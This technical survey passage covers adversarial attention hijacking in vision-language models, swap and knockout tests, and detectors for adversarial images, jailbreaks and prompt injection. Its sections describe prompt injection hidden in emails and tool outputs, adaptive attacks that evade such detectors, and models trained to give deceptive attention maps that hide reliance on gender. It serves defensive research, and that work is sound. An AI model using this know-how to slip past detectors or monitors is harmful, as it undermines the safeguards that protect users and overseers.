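Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but challenged the experiments with replaced weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so it wouldn't produce the weights that experimenters chose separately for each example. They also argued that attention can provide one valid explanation even if others exist ("existence does not entail exclusivity").

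Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether each task needed learned attention. On a set of news articles, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for normal attention, so changing the weights on that task could reveal little. They then successfully trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention, but the alternative weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. The alternative weights were also usually less useful than the original ones when imposed on a simpler model that processed each word separately. On IMDb, that model scored 0.700 with the alternative weights and 0.905 with the original ones.

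Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible to a person or faithful to what the model did. They agree that anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention weights should be cautious.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that training can make attention misleading. They trained models to give little total attention weight to certain words while still relying on them, with little loss of accuracy. In a human study, the resulting attention maps misled participants into thinking that a model biased against gender minorities did not rely on gender.

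Jain and Wallace's results mean that a heatmap of an attacked image is not enough to explain a VLM's answer, though they don't show that attention was irrelevant. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is a reason to test with weights the model itself computed for a clean or attacked image, instead of searching for weights that give a desired answer. Pruthi and colleagues show that a token can influence the output despite receiving little attention. Their result matters most when the tester doesn't trust whoever trained the model, since it gives no evidence that ordinary training hides a token's influence in this way.

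### Swapping weights and values

In a swap test, the tester runs the model on the clean image and the attacked image with the same question and the same fixed answer, so that every token has a counterpart in the other run. The tester saves the attention weights and value vectors from every head and layer, then copies parts of one run into the other.

| Run | What the tester imposes | Result to look for | What that result supports |
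|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Clean weights | The right answer returns | The attack needed the shift in attention |
| Clean | Attacked weights | The answer fails | The shift in attention was enough to cause the failure |
| Attacked | Clean values | The right answer returns | The attack needed the changed values |
| Clean | Attacked values | The answer fails | The changed values were enough to cause the failure |

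More than one of these results can occur at once. Using the numbers from the earlier example, suppose an attack raises an image token's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 and lengthens its value vector from 0.1 to 5 in the direction of a wrong answer. The token's contribution towards that answer is then:

| | Clean values | Attacked values |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Attacked weights | 0.09 | 4.5 |

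If the wrong answer needs a contribution of at least 1, the attack succeeds only when both the weights and the values are changed, so restoring the clean version of either one brings back the right answer. A tester who restored only the clean weights would attribute the whole failure to attention, although it also depended on the changed values.

The product rule used earlier for small changes gains a third part when the changes in weight, $\Delta w$, and value, $\Delta v$, are large:

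$$\Delta o_i = \sum_j \Delta w_{ij}\, v_j + \sum_j w_{ij}\, \Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta w_{ij}\, \Delta v_j$$

In the example, the three parts are 0.08, 0.49 and 3.92. Most of the damage comes from the last part, which is nonzero only when both the weight and the value change.

In a single attention operation, putting clean weights into the attacked run is equivalent to putting attacked values into the clean run, because both combine clean weights with attacked values. In a full model, the results can differ because each token also carries information forward from earlier layers, outside the attention operation. If only one of these runs gives the right answer, some of the damage probably travels by a route that the swap didn't cover.

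Counting only right and wrong answers can miss a partial recovery. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, use a restoration score for swaps of internal states, and a tester can adapt it to attention weights. Let $y$ be the right answer, $x$ the clean input, $x'$ the attacked input and $x'_W$ the attacked run with clean weights:

$$R = \frac{P(y \mid x'_W) - P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')}$$

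If the probability of the right answer is 0.9 on the clean image, 0.1 on the attacked image and 0.7 after the swap, the score is 0.75. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead uses the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect answers before they become probabilities. This difference can reveal changes that are hard to see in a probability close to 0 or 1.

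The tester can also vary the strength of the swap. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) transfers internal states between paired inputs in both directions, at strengths of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The same approach works for attention weights because a mixture of two sets of weights still sums to 1:

$$w_{ij}^{\text{mix}} = (1-\varepsilon)\, w_{ij}^{\text{attacked}} + \varepsilon\, w_{ij}^{\text{clean}}$$

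A recovery that grows steadily with $\varepsilon$ is more convincing than one that appears at a single strength.

### Knockout and the routes from image to answer

Attention knockout is a simpler intervention that sets the attention weights between chosen tokens to zero. The remaining weights increase so that they still sum to one, and the resulting drop in accuracy is called the knockout loss. Kaduri and colleagues used this method to stop the answer tokens from attending to the image.

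That test revealed a route through the question tokens. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found a more direct route in LLaVA-1.5. The model seemed to take in context from the wider image in earlier layers, then extract information about the object from the relevant image tokens in later layers.

Salazar and colleagues found that models have both routes and that the task affects which one they use. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on pairs of images with the same question but different answers. They then replaced the internal states of the question tokens with those from the other image's run and left the image tokens unchanged. If the answer matched the other image, the model was relying on the question tokens. In separate tests, they blocked each route with knockout. The table gives their results for photographs, with accuracy changes in percentage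 points.

| Task | Answers that followed the swapped question tokens | Change with the last token cut off from the image | Change with the question tokens cut off from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relating two objects' positions | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Locating an object in the image | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

The model predicts its answer from the last token. When naming an object, the model normally read the information directly from the image tokens, but blocking that route did no harm because the question tokens held enough information to identify the object. When the researchers replaced the image with random noise and supplied only the question tokens' states from the original photograph, the model still named the right object 81.9% of the time.

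Knockout shows whether a model can work without a link, while swapping states between two ordinary images shows more about what it normally uses. The route can also depend on the prompt. Object naming relied more on the question tokens when the prompt listed the possible answers.

A test of attention hijacking has to cover the attention of both the question tokens and the answer tokens. If an attack redirects the question tokens' attention, restoring clean attention weights only for the answer tokens may not undo the damage. The test should also use the type of question on which the attack succeeded, since a result for questions about naming objects may not hold for questions about their positions.

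The effect of an intervention can also depend on when it is made during the response. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocked the answer tokens' attention to the image in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. This caused no observed loss of accuracy when the model answered immediately, but accuracy fell when it reasoned step by step. In a counting task, they also replaced the image's stored keys and values with those from a recoloured image that had a different correct count. The model's answers shifted towards the new count if the replacement came before it had written down the relevant colours, but no shift was observed if the replacement came afterwards.

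A test that intervenes only late in a long answer could therefore miss harm that attention capture caused earlier. Osaka and colleagues also replaced keys and values together in their swap, so the result shows that the image's content mattered at that stage but doesn't separate the effect of attention weights from that of values.

### How interventions mislead

Imposing weights from an attacked run on a clean run can combine weights and values in a way that never occurs in normal use. If the clean run then fails, that unfamiliar combination may be the cause. A useful control is to impose weights from an image with random noise of the same strength as the attack. The tester should also impose a run's own weights on itself, which should change nothing. Osaka and colleagues ran this second check with keys and values instead of weights, and the model reproduced its original output token for token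 in every case they checked.

The type of failure also helps identify the cause. General breakdown is an unlikely explanation if the attacked weights make the model give the attacker's chosen reply, but it remains plausible if they only produce some wrong answer.

Breakdown can't easily explain why clean weights would restore the right answer, but a hint might. Clean weights direct the model to the tokens that show the relevant object, so they might improve the answer even when the attack worked entirely through values. To check this, the tester can impose clean weights on images damaged by ordinary noise or blur. If accuracy recovers just as much, the recovery isn't specific to attention hijacking.

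Other routes can hide the real effect of blocking one, as the object-naming results show. Osaka and colleagues warn that the model may have used the image information even when knockout loss is zero. Blocking several routes together helps, but it also takes the model further from its normal state.

Testers can reach opposite conclusions depending on which internal states they replace. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested how VLMs handle images that contradict general knowledge, such as a blue banana, by replacing internal states with those from a run with a yellow banana. Replacing only the last token's state, the usual method for text models, left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged. Replacing the states of the whole sequence had a very different effect. Replacing only the text tokens' states changed at most 2% of answers in any of the nine models. In the tests by Salazar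 and colleagues, by contrast, the question tokens determined most answers about spatial relations.

The whole-sequence transfer also worked in only one direction, pushing a model away from the answer that matched the picture but never towards it. Tests in both directions are therefore necessary, because someone who tested only the ineffective direction would have concluded that the states didn't matter.

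### From correlation to direct intervention

Correlation is the weakest evidence that attention caused a failure. For example, *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) perturbed 1,000 randomly chosen image regions one at a time and measured how much each perturbation advanced the attack's objective. In most layers of three VLMs, perturbing regions that had more attention before the attack tended to change the objective more.

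The objective measured how closely CLIP encoders matched the image to a target description, not how likely the VLM was to give that description. The correlation may therefore arise because both the VLM's attention and the CLIP encoders respond strongly to prominent objects, and it could exist even if the attack didn't work through attention.

Kwak and colleagues then used an attention map from an open model to choose which regions to perturb in images for other models. They counted an attempt as successful when a language model judged the resulting caption similar enough to the target description. The table gives success rates in percent.

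| Target model | High-attention regions | Random regions | Low-attention regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.8 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 64.8 | 62.9 | 60.5 |

Choosing high-attention regions helped, but most of the attack's success didn't depend on it. If each rate comes from the study's full set of 1,000 images, the 1.9-point advantage over random regions on Qwen3-VL is small enough to be due to chance.

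In a separate test on Qwen3-VL-8B, perturbing the region with the most attention roughly halved the attention it received, whereas capture would have increased it. Attacks on random regions also reduced attention to the original high-attention region. A drop in attention to the main object is therefore weak evidence of how an attack works.

Removing the attention objective from an attack provides stronger evidence. In the InternVL-2.5 test, the attack without this objective rarely worked on irrelevant questions. But removing the objective also produces a different image, which changes the value vectors as well as the attention weights. The objective might therefore help by finding images whose content has a stronger effect on the answer. The attention-only attack on DETR has the same limitation.

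Changing the model's attention directly gives the strongest evidence because the attacked image stays the same. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) increased Qwen-VL's attention to the system prompt, and the success rate of an attack on the model's safety instructions fell from 88.0% to 26.0%. The paper concludes that the loss of attention to the system prompt was necessary for the attack to succeed.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the intervention boosted attention without setting it to its clean level. It added 2 to the score of every system-prompt token, which multiplies each token's weight by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales the total. If those tokens held 10% of the attention in a head, the boost would raise their share to about 45%. If their clean share was 20%, that would be more than twice the usual attention. The extra attention could overcome an attack that worked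 through values and never reduced attention to the system prompt. Comparing the boosted share with the clean one would show whether the intervention overshot.

The VLA defence that blocked attention to suspicious tokens also intervened directly, but blocking removes the tokens' content along with their attention weight. Imposing the attention weights from the clean image would test the shift in attention separately, because the patch's content would stay in place. The full two-way swap requires only white-box access and a clean copy of the image, but it appears that no one has published the results of one on an attacked VLM.

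## Building and judging a detector that reads attention maps

Testers can compare the attention map of an attacked image with that of the clean original, but a service that receives images from strangers has no original, so its detector has to judge each image alone. Some detectors learn what normal attention looks like from examples, and others reconstruct the image and use the result as a substitute original. Several catch nearly every attack in their own tests, but they often raise too many false alarms for a service where attacks are rare, and few have been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked.

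### How PIP works

*PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents what appears to be the first detector of this kind for VLMs. Its main model was a version of InstructBLIP whose connector turns every photograph into 32 image tokens. The language model has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

They first asked 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 1,000 questions about numbers and 1,000 open questions about clean images. Attention to the 32 image tokens followed a more regular pattern for the yes-or-no questions than for the other two types. They then asked "Is there a clock?" about clean and attacked versions of 1,000 images, regardless of what the images showed. In the layer they display, attention to two of the 32 tokens differed visibly between the clean and attacked images.

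The detector uses this difference as follows:

1. Take 5,000 clean photographs from COCO and make an attacked copy of each, with a budget of 8/255, that pushes the model's answer away from the right one.
2. Run the model on all 10,000 images with the clock question, and record the attention from the first output token to the image tokens in every layer and head.
3. Keep only the largest weight across the heads of each layer. This leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers per image.
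4. Train a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned coefficient and compares the sum with a threshold.
5. For each new image, run the model once more with the clock question and apply the classifier.

In symbols, the detector raises an alarm when

$$\sum_{l=1}^{32} \sum_{j=1}^{32} \beta_{lj}\, \max_h w_{j}^{(l,h)} > b$$

where $w_j^{(l,h)}$ is the weight on image token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and training sets the coefficients $\beta_{lj}$ and the threshold $b$. The detector ignores the reply, so it doesn't matter whether the picture contains a clock. Asking the same question every time also removes the influence of the user's question on the map.

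The classifier is more likely to raise an alarm when attention rises if the coefficient is positive, or when attention falls if it is negative. It receives no attention weights for the text tokens, so an alarm means that the pattern of attention to the image looks unusual, which is weak evidence that the image took attention from the question.

### Where the false alarms come from

Recall is the share of attacked images that a detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are attacked.

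Zhang and colleagues tested PIP on 1,000 clean images mixed with either 1,000 or 100 attacked ones. Some attacks targeted the model's answer, as in training, and others targeted only the vision encoder's output. They also tried C&W, a different attack method. The table gives percentages, and its recall figures come from the tests with 1,000 attacked images. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

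| Photographs | Attack | Recall | Precision, one clean image per attack | Precision, ten clean images per attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Answer | 96.5 | 99.0 | 90.5 | 1 |
| COCO | Encoder | 100 | 90.9 | 50.0 | 10 |
| COCO | Answer, C&W | 97.8 | 99.0 | 90.8 | 1 |
| ImageNet | Answer | 93.8 | 90.4 | 48.7 | 10 |
| ImageNet | Encoder | 100 | 90.9 | 50.0 | 10 |
| ImageNet | Answer, C&W | 95.8 | 90.6 | 49.2 | 10 |

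The 10% false-alarm rate reported for the COCO encoder test looks like a copying error, because the figures for that test are identical to those for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rate to the mismatch between the training attack and the test attack, but a false alarm involves only a clean image and the classifier, so the choice of attack can't affect it. All the other results for this model with one question give false-alarm rates of 1% on COCO and 10% on ImageNet. The likelier cause of the higher rate is therefore the change of photographs, since PIP was trained on COCO.

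To reduce false alarms, they added two more irrelevant questions, each with its own classifier. On ImageNet, they counted an alarm only if all three classifiers agreed. This lowered the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5.7% and recall for the answer attack from 93.8% to 90.3%. If each classifier had a 10% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, all three would agree on a false alarm only 0.1% of the time, so the same unusual photographs must often trigger all three. Adding more questions of this kind would probably help little.

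On COCO, they required only two alarms out of three, and the false-alarm rate was 1.2%, no better than with one question. They chose the stricter rule for the dataset with more false alarms, so a service would need a sample of its own clean images to choose between the rules.

PIP transferred well to stronger attacks but poorly to faint ones. The classifier trained on perturbations of 8/255 caught 98.5% of attacked images at 16/255, 82.8% at 4/255 and 38.2% at 2/255. The tests counted every altered image as an attack, whether or not it changed the model's answer, so some of the faint attacks PIP missed may have been harmless.

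Zhang and colleagues also trained separate classifiers for six other versions of InstructBLIP and its predecessor BLIP-2. Recall ranged from 92% to 98%, and false-alarm rates from about 1% to 5%. They then ran a black-box test on 200 images that an earlier study, Attack-Bard, had altered to mislead commercial chatbots. PIP caught 98% to 100% of these images on four versions of InstructBLIP, with false-alarm rates of 4% to 11%.

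PIP's evaluation did not include clean images with random noise added. Its classifier learned to separate clean images from attacked ones, and any fine noise might be enough to trigger it. If so, it would also flag grainy or heavily compressed photographs. Anyone building such a detector should include clean images that have been compressed, resized or had random noise added, and label them as harmless in both training and testing.

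### When attacks are rare

Real services probably receive far more than ten clean images for every attacked one. If a detector has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, and there are $k$ clean images for each attacked one, its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + k f}$$

Suppose a service receives 100,000 clean images and 100 attacked ones in a day. A detector with 100% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags all 100 attacked images and 10,000 clean ones, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is only about 1%. The table gives the precision for other cases, also with 100% recall.

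| Clean images per attack | 10% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Better recall can't solve this problem, because recall in these examples is already perfect. When one in a thousand images is an attack, about half of the alarms are false even if the detector flags only one in a thousand clean images.

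Showing that a detector has such a low false-alarm rate takes a large test. If none of 1,000 clean images triggers an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The acceptable rate depends on what happens after an alarm. A 1% rate may be fine if an alarm starts a slower check, but too high if the service refuses the user's request.

Many studies report a different measure, the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector can have a high AUROC and still make the errors that matter most here. Suppose 5% of clean images score higher than every attacked image and the rest score lower. The AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that allows only 1% false alarms catches no attacks.

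### Attention as a sign of prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in data that a language model processes, such as an email, to make the model follow it instead of the user's instruction. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that certain attention heads in text models then shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. Attacks that succeeded more often tended to reduce attention to the original instruction more.

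Their detector adds up the attention from the prompt's last token to the user's instruction in each of a few chosen heads. It averages these sums into a focus score and raises an alarm if the score is too low. To choose the heads, they used 30 sentences written by GPT-4, with and without a simple injected instruction. They kept a head only if its average attention to the user's instruction in clean prompts, minus four standard deviations, exceeded its average in attacked prompts plus four standard deviations.

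In Llama-3-8B, this strict rule kept about 0.3% of the heads. Using only those heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on deepset, a dataset of single prompts with and without injections, compared with 0.821 using all heads. Across five models and two datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.97 to 1.00.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the method on agents, where injected instructions arrive inside long outputs from tools such as banking software. Following the released code, they defined the focus score of a head as

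$$F = \frac{A_I}{A_I + A_D}$$

where $A_I$ and $A_D$ are the attention shares of the instruction and the data. They also built AttnDA, which uses every head and weights it by how well it separates clean from attacked prompts:

$$\beta_h \propto \frac{\mu_h^{\text{attacked}} - \mu_h^{\text{clean}}}{\operatorname{Var}_h^{\text{attacked}} + \operatorname{Var}_h^{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\operatorname{Var}$ are the mean and variance of a head's focus score (the full formula adds a small stabilising term). The table gives the AUROC averaged over five models. "Simple" means the training prompts came from the original method's synthetic data, and "matching" means they came from the same dataset as the test.

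| Test data | Attention Tracker, simple | AttnDA, simple | Attention Tracker, matching | AttnDA, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tools) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, the original method did little better than guessing, even with matching training data, partly because it assumes that an attack always draws attention away from the user's instruction. In Qwen2-1.5B, the focus score rose under attack in about 42% of heads. Attention Tracker discards such heads, while AttnDA can learn from them. The labels also seem to record whether a prompt contained an injected instruction, not whether the model obeyed it, so in some cases attention may have stayed on the user's instruction because the attack failed.

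AttnDA's score of 0.94 depends on training with examples from the same kind of task, since it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo when trained on other data. The samples are also small. Kawasaki and Lee used 51 AgentDojo prompts and only 16 clean ones from InjecAgent, where a single false alarm means a false alarm rate of 6%.

The same focus score could work for a VLM, with the question as the instruction and the image as the data, but it would depend strongly on image resolution. In the earlier example, where the question received 0.32 of the attention and the image 0.48, the focus score is 0.40. Quadrupling the number of image tokens, with the attention scores unchanged, lowers it to 0.14, so an ordinary high-resolution photograph could look like an attack.

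### Reconstructing a missing original

A detector can also make its own reference image. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*, did this for vision transformers that classify images. Their method hides random patches of the image and uses a separate network to fill them in from the patches that remain. Both versions then go through the classifier. If $A(x)$ is the attention map of the original in a chosen layer and $A(x')$ is that of the reconstruction, the detector raises an alarm when

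$$\|A(x) - A(x')\|_2 > \tau$$

A similar detector compares the class tokens of an image and its reconstruction. Reconstruction should change a clean image little but disrupt a computed attack pattern, so the tokens should differ more for attacked images. The reconstruction network learns only from clean images, so the detector doesn't depend on examples of particular attacks. Sun and colleagues set the thresholds to allow 1% or 5% false alarms.

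They tested nine attacks, including Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool, on three datasets of small images. They report AUROCs at or near 1 for the better of the two detectors. They also found that the deepest layers, which detectors for convolutional networks commonly use, were not always the best choice. *PROTEGO* (2025) instead trains a detector on features from the transformer and reports AUROCs above 0.95 for six attacks.

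These results are encouraging for detecting attacks on a VLM's vision encoder, but they come from classifiers, where only the class label had to be protected. A VLM detector of this type would also have to handle charts and documents, where a hidden patch may contain a number or word that can't be predicted from the rest of the image. The reconstruction could then differ greatly from the original even if the original is clean.

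### Denoising and hidden states

Other detectors leave attention maps aside. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, introduced CIDER, which looks for images altered to defeat a model's safety training. It compares the image with the text of the request before and after removing noise from the image. If $e_t$, $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$ are the vectors for the text, the image and the denoised image, it raises an alarm when

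$$\cos(e_t, e_x) - \cos(e_t, e_{x'}) > \tau$$

CIDER is based on the idea that the attack makes the image's vector resemble that of a harmful request, and that denoising removes some of that resemblance. With a threshold that let 95% of clean images pass, it caught about 80% of attacked images in the main test and 94% in a test with another attack. It needs no access to the protected model.

But CIDER also lowered scores on ordinary tasks by about 30%, far more than a 5% false-alarm rate would suggest. This may be because Xu and colleagues set the threshold using harmful requests paired with unrelated clean images. In ordinary use, the question usually concerns the image, so blurring away detail can lower their similarity even when nobody has attacked the image.

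*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares CIDER with several other detectors on the same inputs. The paper's own detector, LoD, uses hidden states, the vectors that represent tokens as they pass from one layer to the next. In each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that the model treats the request as unsafe. A small network learns to reproduce the usual pattern of these estimates for safe requests, and it flags any request whose pattern it can't reproduce accurately.

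The table gives the AUROC averaged over six attacks on safety training, and the detection time per input on LLaVA-1.6.

| Detector | What it uses | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CogVLM | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | Denoising | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| JailGuard | Replies to altered inputs | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 15.2 |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| HiddenDetect | Hidden states | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.7 |
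| LoD | Hidden states | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.3 |

CIDER did about as well as guessing. It is designed to detect computed perturbations, which four of the six attacks don't use, but it also scored below 0.5 in five of the six tests with the two attacks that do. CIDER had originally caught 80% of one of those two attacks. The safe inputs in this comparison were ordinary questions about matching pictures, which supports the explanation for CIDER's 30% loss on everyday tasks.

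LoD's scores are high, but all the attacked inputs contained harmful requests and all the clean ones were harmless, so a detector could do well by recognising harmful requests rather than attacks. LoD might therefore miss an image that makes a model answer "None." to every harmless question, which is the kind of failure that matters most for attention hijacking. The threshold that Liang and colleagues suggest for practical use would also flag about 10% of safe inputs.

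The scores depend heavily on the test set-up. An earlier version of the study, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reported an average AUROC of 0.73 for JailGuard on LLaVA. The later version reported 0.48, with a lower score for every attack that both versions cover. Small differences between detectors from separate papers are therefore not a good reason to prefer one.

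None of these comparisons includes PIP or another detector that reads attention maps. The closest comparison on the same data comes from text models, where Kawasaki and Lee trained a simple classifier on the last layer's hidden states. When the training and test datasets matched, its AUROC averaged 0.94, compared with 0.92 for AttnDA and 0.87 for Attention Tracker. When they differed, it fell to 0.58, while AttnDA scored 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75. Attention weights may transfer better because they contain less information about particular words and there are fewer of them to fit.

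*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that measures how closely a CLIP-style model matches an image with a fixed set of general descriptions, and how those matches change when the image is slightly altered. The detector uses neither attention maps nor hidden states from a language model. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that it kept much of its performance on attacks absent from its training. It could screen images before they reach a VLM, but it can only detect an attack that disturbs the CLIP-style model it uses.

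### Moving a detector to another model

PIP's classifier works for only one model, because each of its coefficients belongs to a particular layer and image token. A model with 40 layers produces a different set of numbers. Even an update that keeps the same layers can change what normal attention looks like, so the operator would have to retrain the classifier.

A linear classifier with one coefficient per image token is harder to apply to newer VLMs. PIP's models always produce 32 image tokens, and the connector learns a role for each. In LLaVA-1.5, the 27th image token instead represents a fixed place in the picture, which may show a face in one photograph and sky in the next. In Qwen3-VL, even the number of image tokens changes with the photograph, and the classifier can't accept inputs of varying length.

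A detector for such models would have to summarise each layer with a fixed set of measurements, such as the image's total share of attention, the largest weight on a single token and the number of tokens needed to account for half of the image's attention. All three can change with resolution, so the clean training set should cover the full range of image sizes the service accepts. Summaries also discard the positions of individual tokens, and nobody seems to have shown that PIP would remain accurate without that information.

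Ordinary attention sinks are another likely source of false alarms. PIP keeps the largest weight across heads, so it is sensitive to any token that draws heavy attention. The classifier can learn to ignore a sink that appears the same way in every training image, but the number and positions of sinks vary between images, and a watermark or printed word can also attract attention. The clean test set should include plain backgrounds, screenshots, documents and images with captions, with a separate false-alarm rate for each.

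Results on unseen attacks need a similar breakdown. A detector trained on faint perturbations may miss a visible patch, which changes a few tokens strongly instead of all of them slightly. PIP's tests covered only perturbations spread over the image. To measure performance on a new type of attack, the tester must exclude that type from training and keep the alarm threshold fixed. Choosing a new threshold after seeing the results would make the detector look better than it would be in use.

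### Closed models, memory and extra runs

Hung and colleagues point out that outsiders can't read a closed model's attention weights, so its provider would have to run the detector or release a summary such as the focus score.

An outsider could also run a detector on an open model first. PIP's black-box test suggests that this can work, since it used InstructBLIP to detect images that had misled commercial chatbots. An alarm would show only that the image produces unusual attention patterns in the open model.

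A simpler test that needs no attention map may catch images that override every question. If a model answers "Is there a clock?" with an unrelated sentence or a refusal, the reply itself is suspicious. This check would miss an image that changes the answer to only one question, or an image whose fixed reply is "no".

Even with full access, storing attention maps can be slow and take a lot of memory. Fast attention code computes the weighted sums in small blocks and discards the weights, so there is no map to read. Kawasaki and Lee switched to slower code that stores the maps. With a prompt of 2,048 tokens, peak memory rose from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while storing hidden states took only 2.2.

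The number of attention weights grows with the square of the input length. For an input of 12,400 tokens, the 448 heads of Qwen3-VL-2B would produce about 69 billion weights, or roughly 138 gigabytes at two bytes each. But PIP and Attention Tracker need the weights from only one token, about 5.6 million numbers or 11 megabytes. The program could recompute these from the token's query and the stored keys. Kawasaki and Lee suggest this kind of optimization but leave it for future work.

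PIP also needs an extra run of the model for each image, though the run can stop after the first output token. If the first question flags 10% of images, asking two more questions about only those images would raise the average to about 1.2 extra runs per image. In models that place the image before the question, a service could further reduce computation by reusing the image's stored keys and values, because the causal mask keeps them the same for every question. Attention Tracker needs no extra run because it reads the attention weights while the model processes the user's own prompt.

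### Attackers who know the detector

Most of these tests used attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Once a detector is in use, an attacker may learn how it works and look for an input that causes the failure without triggering an alarm. An adaptive test checks whether such inputs exist. The risk is real for detectors that read attention, because the Attention Hijacking experiments showed that small pixel changes can steer attention weights and control the reply at the same time. Attention can also be misleading as an explanation, so a normal map doesn't guarantee normal behaviour.

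Many published defences and detectors have proved ineffective against attacks aimed at them, as Hung and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

PIP and CIDER have no published adaptive test, and the main evaluations of Attention Tracker and AttnDA don't include one. Competitors adapted the attacks in LLMail-Inject to a simulated email assistant, not to AttnDA. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks might manipulate the internal states that LoD reads. *PROTEGO*'s abstract mentions no adaptive test.

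Sun and colleagues tested ViTGuard against an attacker who knew about it and report that it remained robust. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also included attacks aimed at their detector. These tests are better evidence than tests with unaware attackers, but in both cases the people who built the detector also designed the attacks. An independent team with an incentive to break the detector might find a stronger attack.

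An adaptive test should count the attacks that both evade the detector and succeed. Suppose an attack produces the wrong answer on 90 of 100 images when there is no detector. When the attacker also tries to avoid detection, 80 images pass unnoticed, but only 50 of those still produce the wrong answer. The detector's recall is 20%, but it has reduced successful attacks from 90 to 50. The tester should report both the recall and the drop in successful attacks, at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance on clean images.

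## Reducing attention capture

Remedies for attention capture try to restore the right answer, whereas a detector only flags a suspicious image. They adjust attention while the model runs, change the model itself, or clean the input. Researchers developed most of the run-time methods to reduce ordinary hallucinations, and some could strengthen an attack.

### Rebalancing attention at run time

Three recent methods adjust a trained model's attention without retraining it. Their papers all report CHAIR, which measures how often image descriptions mention objects that aren't in the image. The CHAIR figures below are the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one such object.

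Chen, Lyu and colleagues trace many ordinary hallucinations to certain words in the user's instruction. Their method, AID, estimates how much image information each instruction token passes to the answer, then cuts the two most influential tokens off from the image. A final check undoes the cut where it would remove useful information.

On LLaVA-1.5, AID lowered the CHAIR rate from 50.0% to 41.8%, and the model still mentioned 77.1% of the objects that were present. Masking random instruction tokens gave a CHAIR rate of 50.8%, so the reduction depends on which tokens are masked.

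The claim that instruction tokens cause up to 46.7% of hallucinations has weaker support. The evidence is partly that tokens naming absent objects attended to the image in much the same way as certain instruction tokens. But attention sinks can draw heavy attention from many different words, so two tokens may have similar attention maps without one influencing the other. AID also removed only about a sixth of LLaVA-1.5's faulty descriptions, though this doesn't directly conflict with the 46.7% figure, which is the highest among several models and counts hallucinations rather than descriptions.

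*Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* attributes the problem to background image tokens instead. It compares each token's internal vector with the model's vocabulary at each layer. In LLaVA-1.5, the vector for a token showing a phone gradually comes to resemble the word "phone", but the vectors for some heavily attended background tokens resemble the same unrelated word, such as "kwiet", in most layers. The paper calls these inert tokens and finds that the model attends to them more when it names objects that aren't in the image.

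The paper's remedy, HAVAE, selects the attention heads that attend most to the other image tokens, using clean images. It then increases those heads' attention to the whole image:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} + \alpha\,\bar{w}_{ij}$$

Here $j$ is an image token, $\bar{w}_{ij}$ is the average weight across the layer's heads, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the increase.

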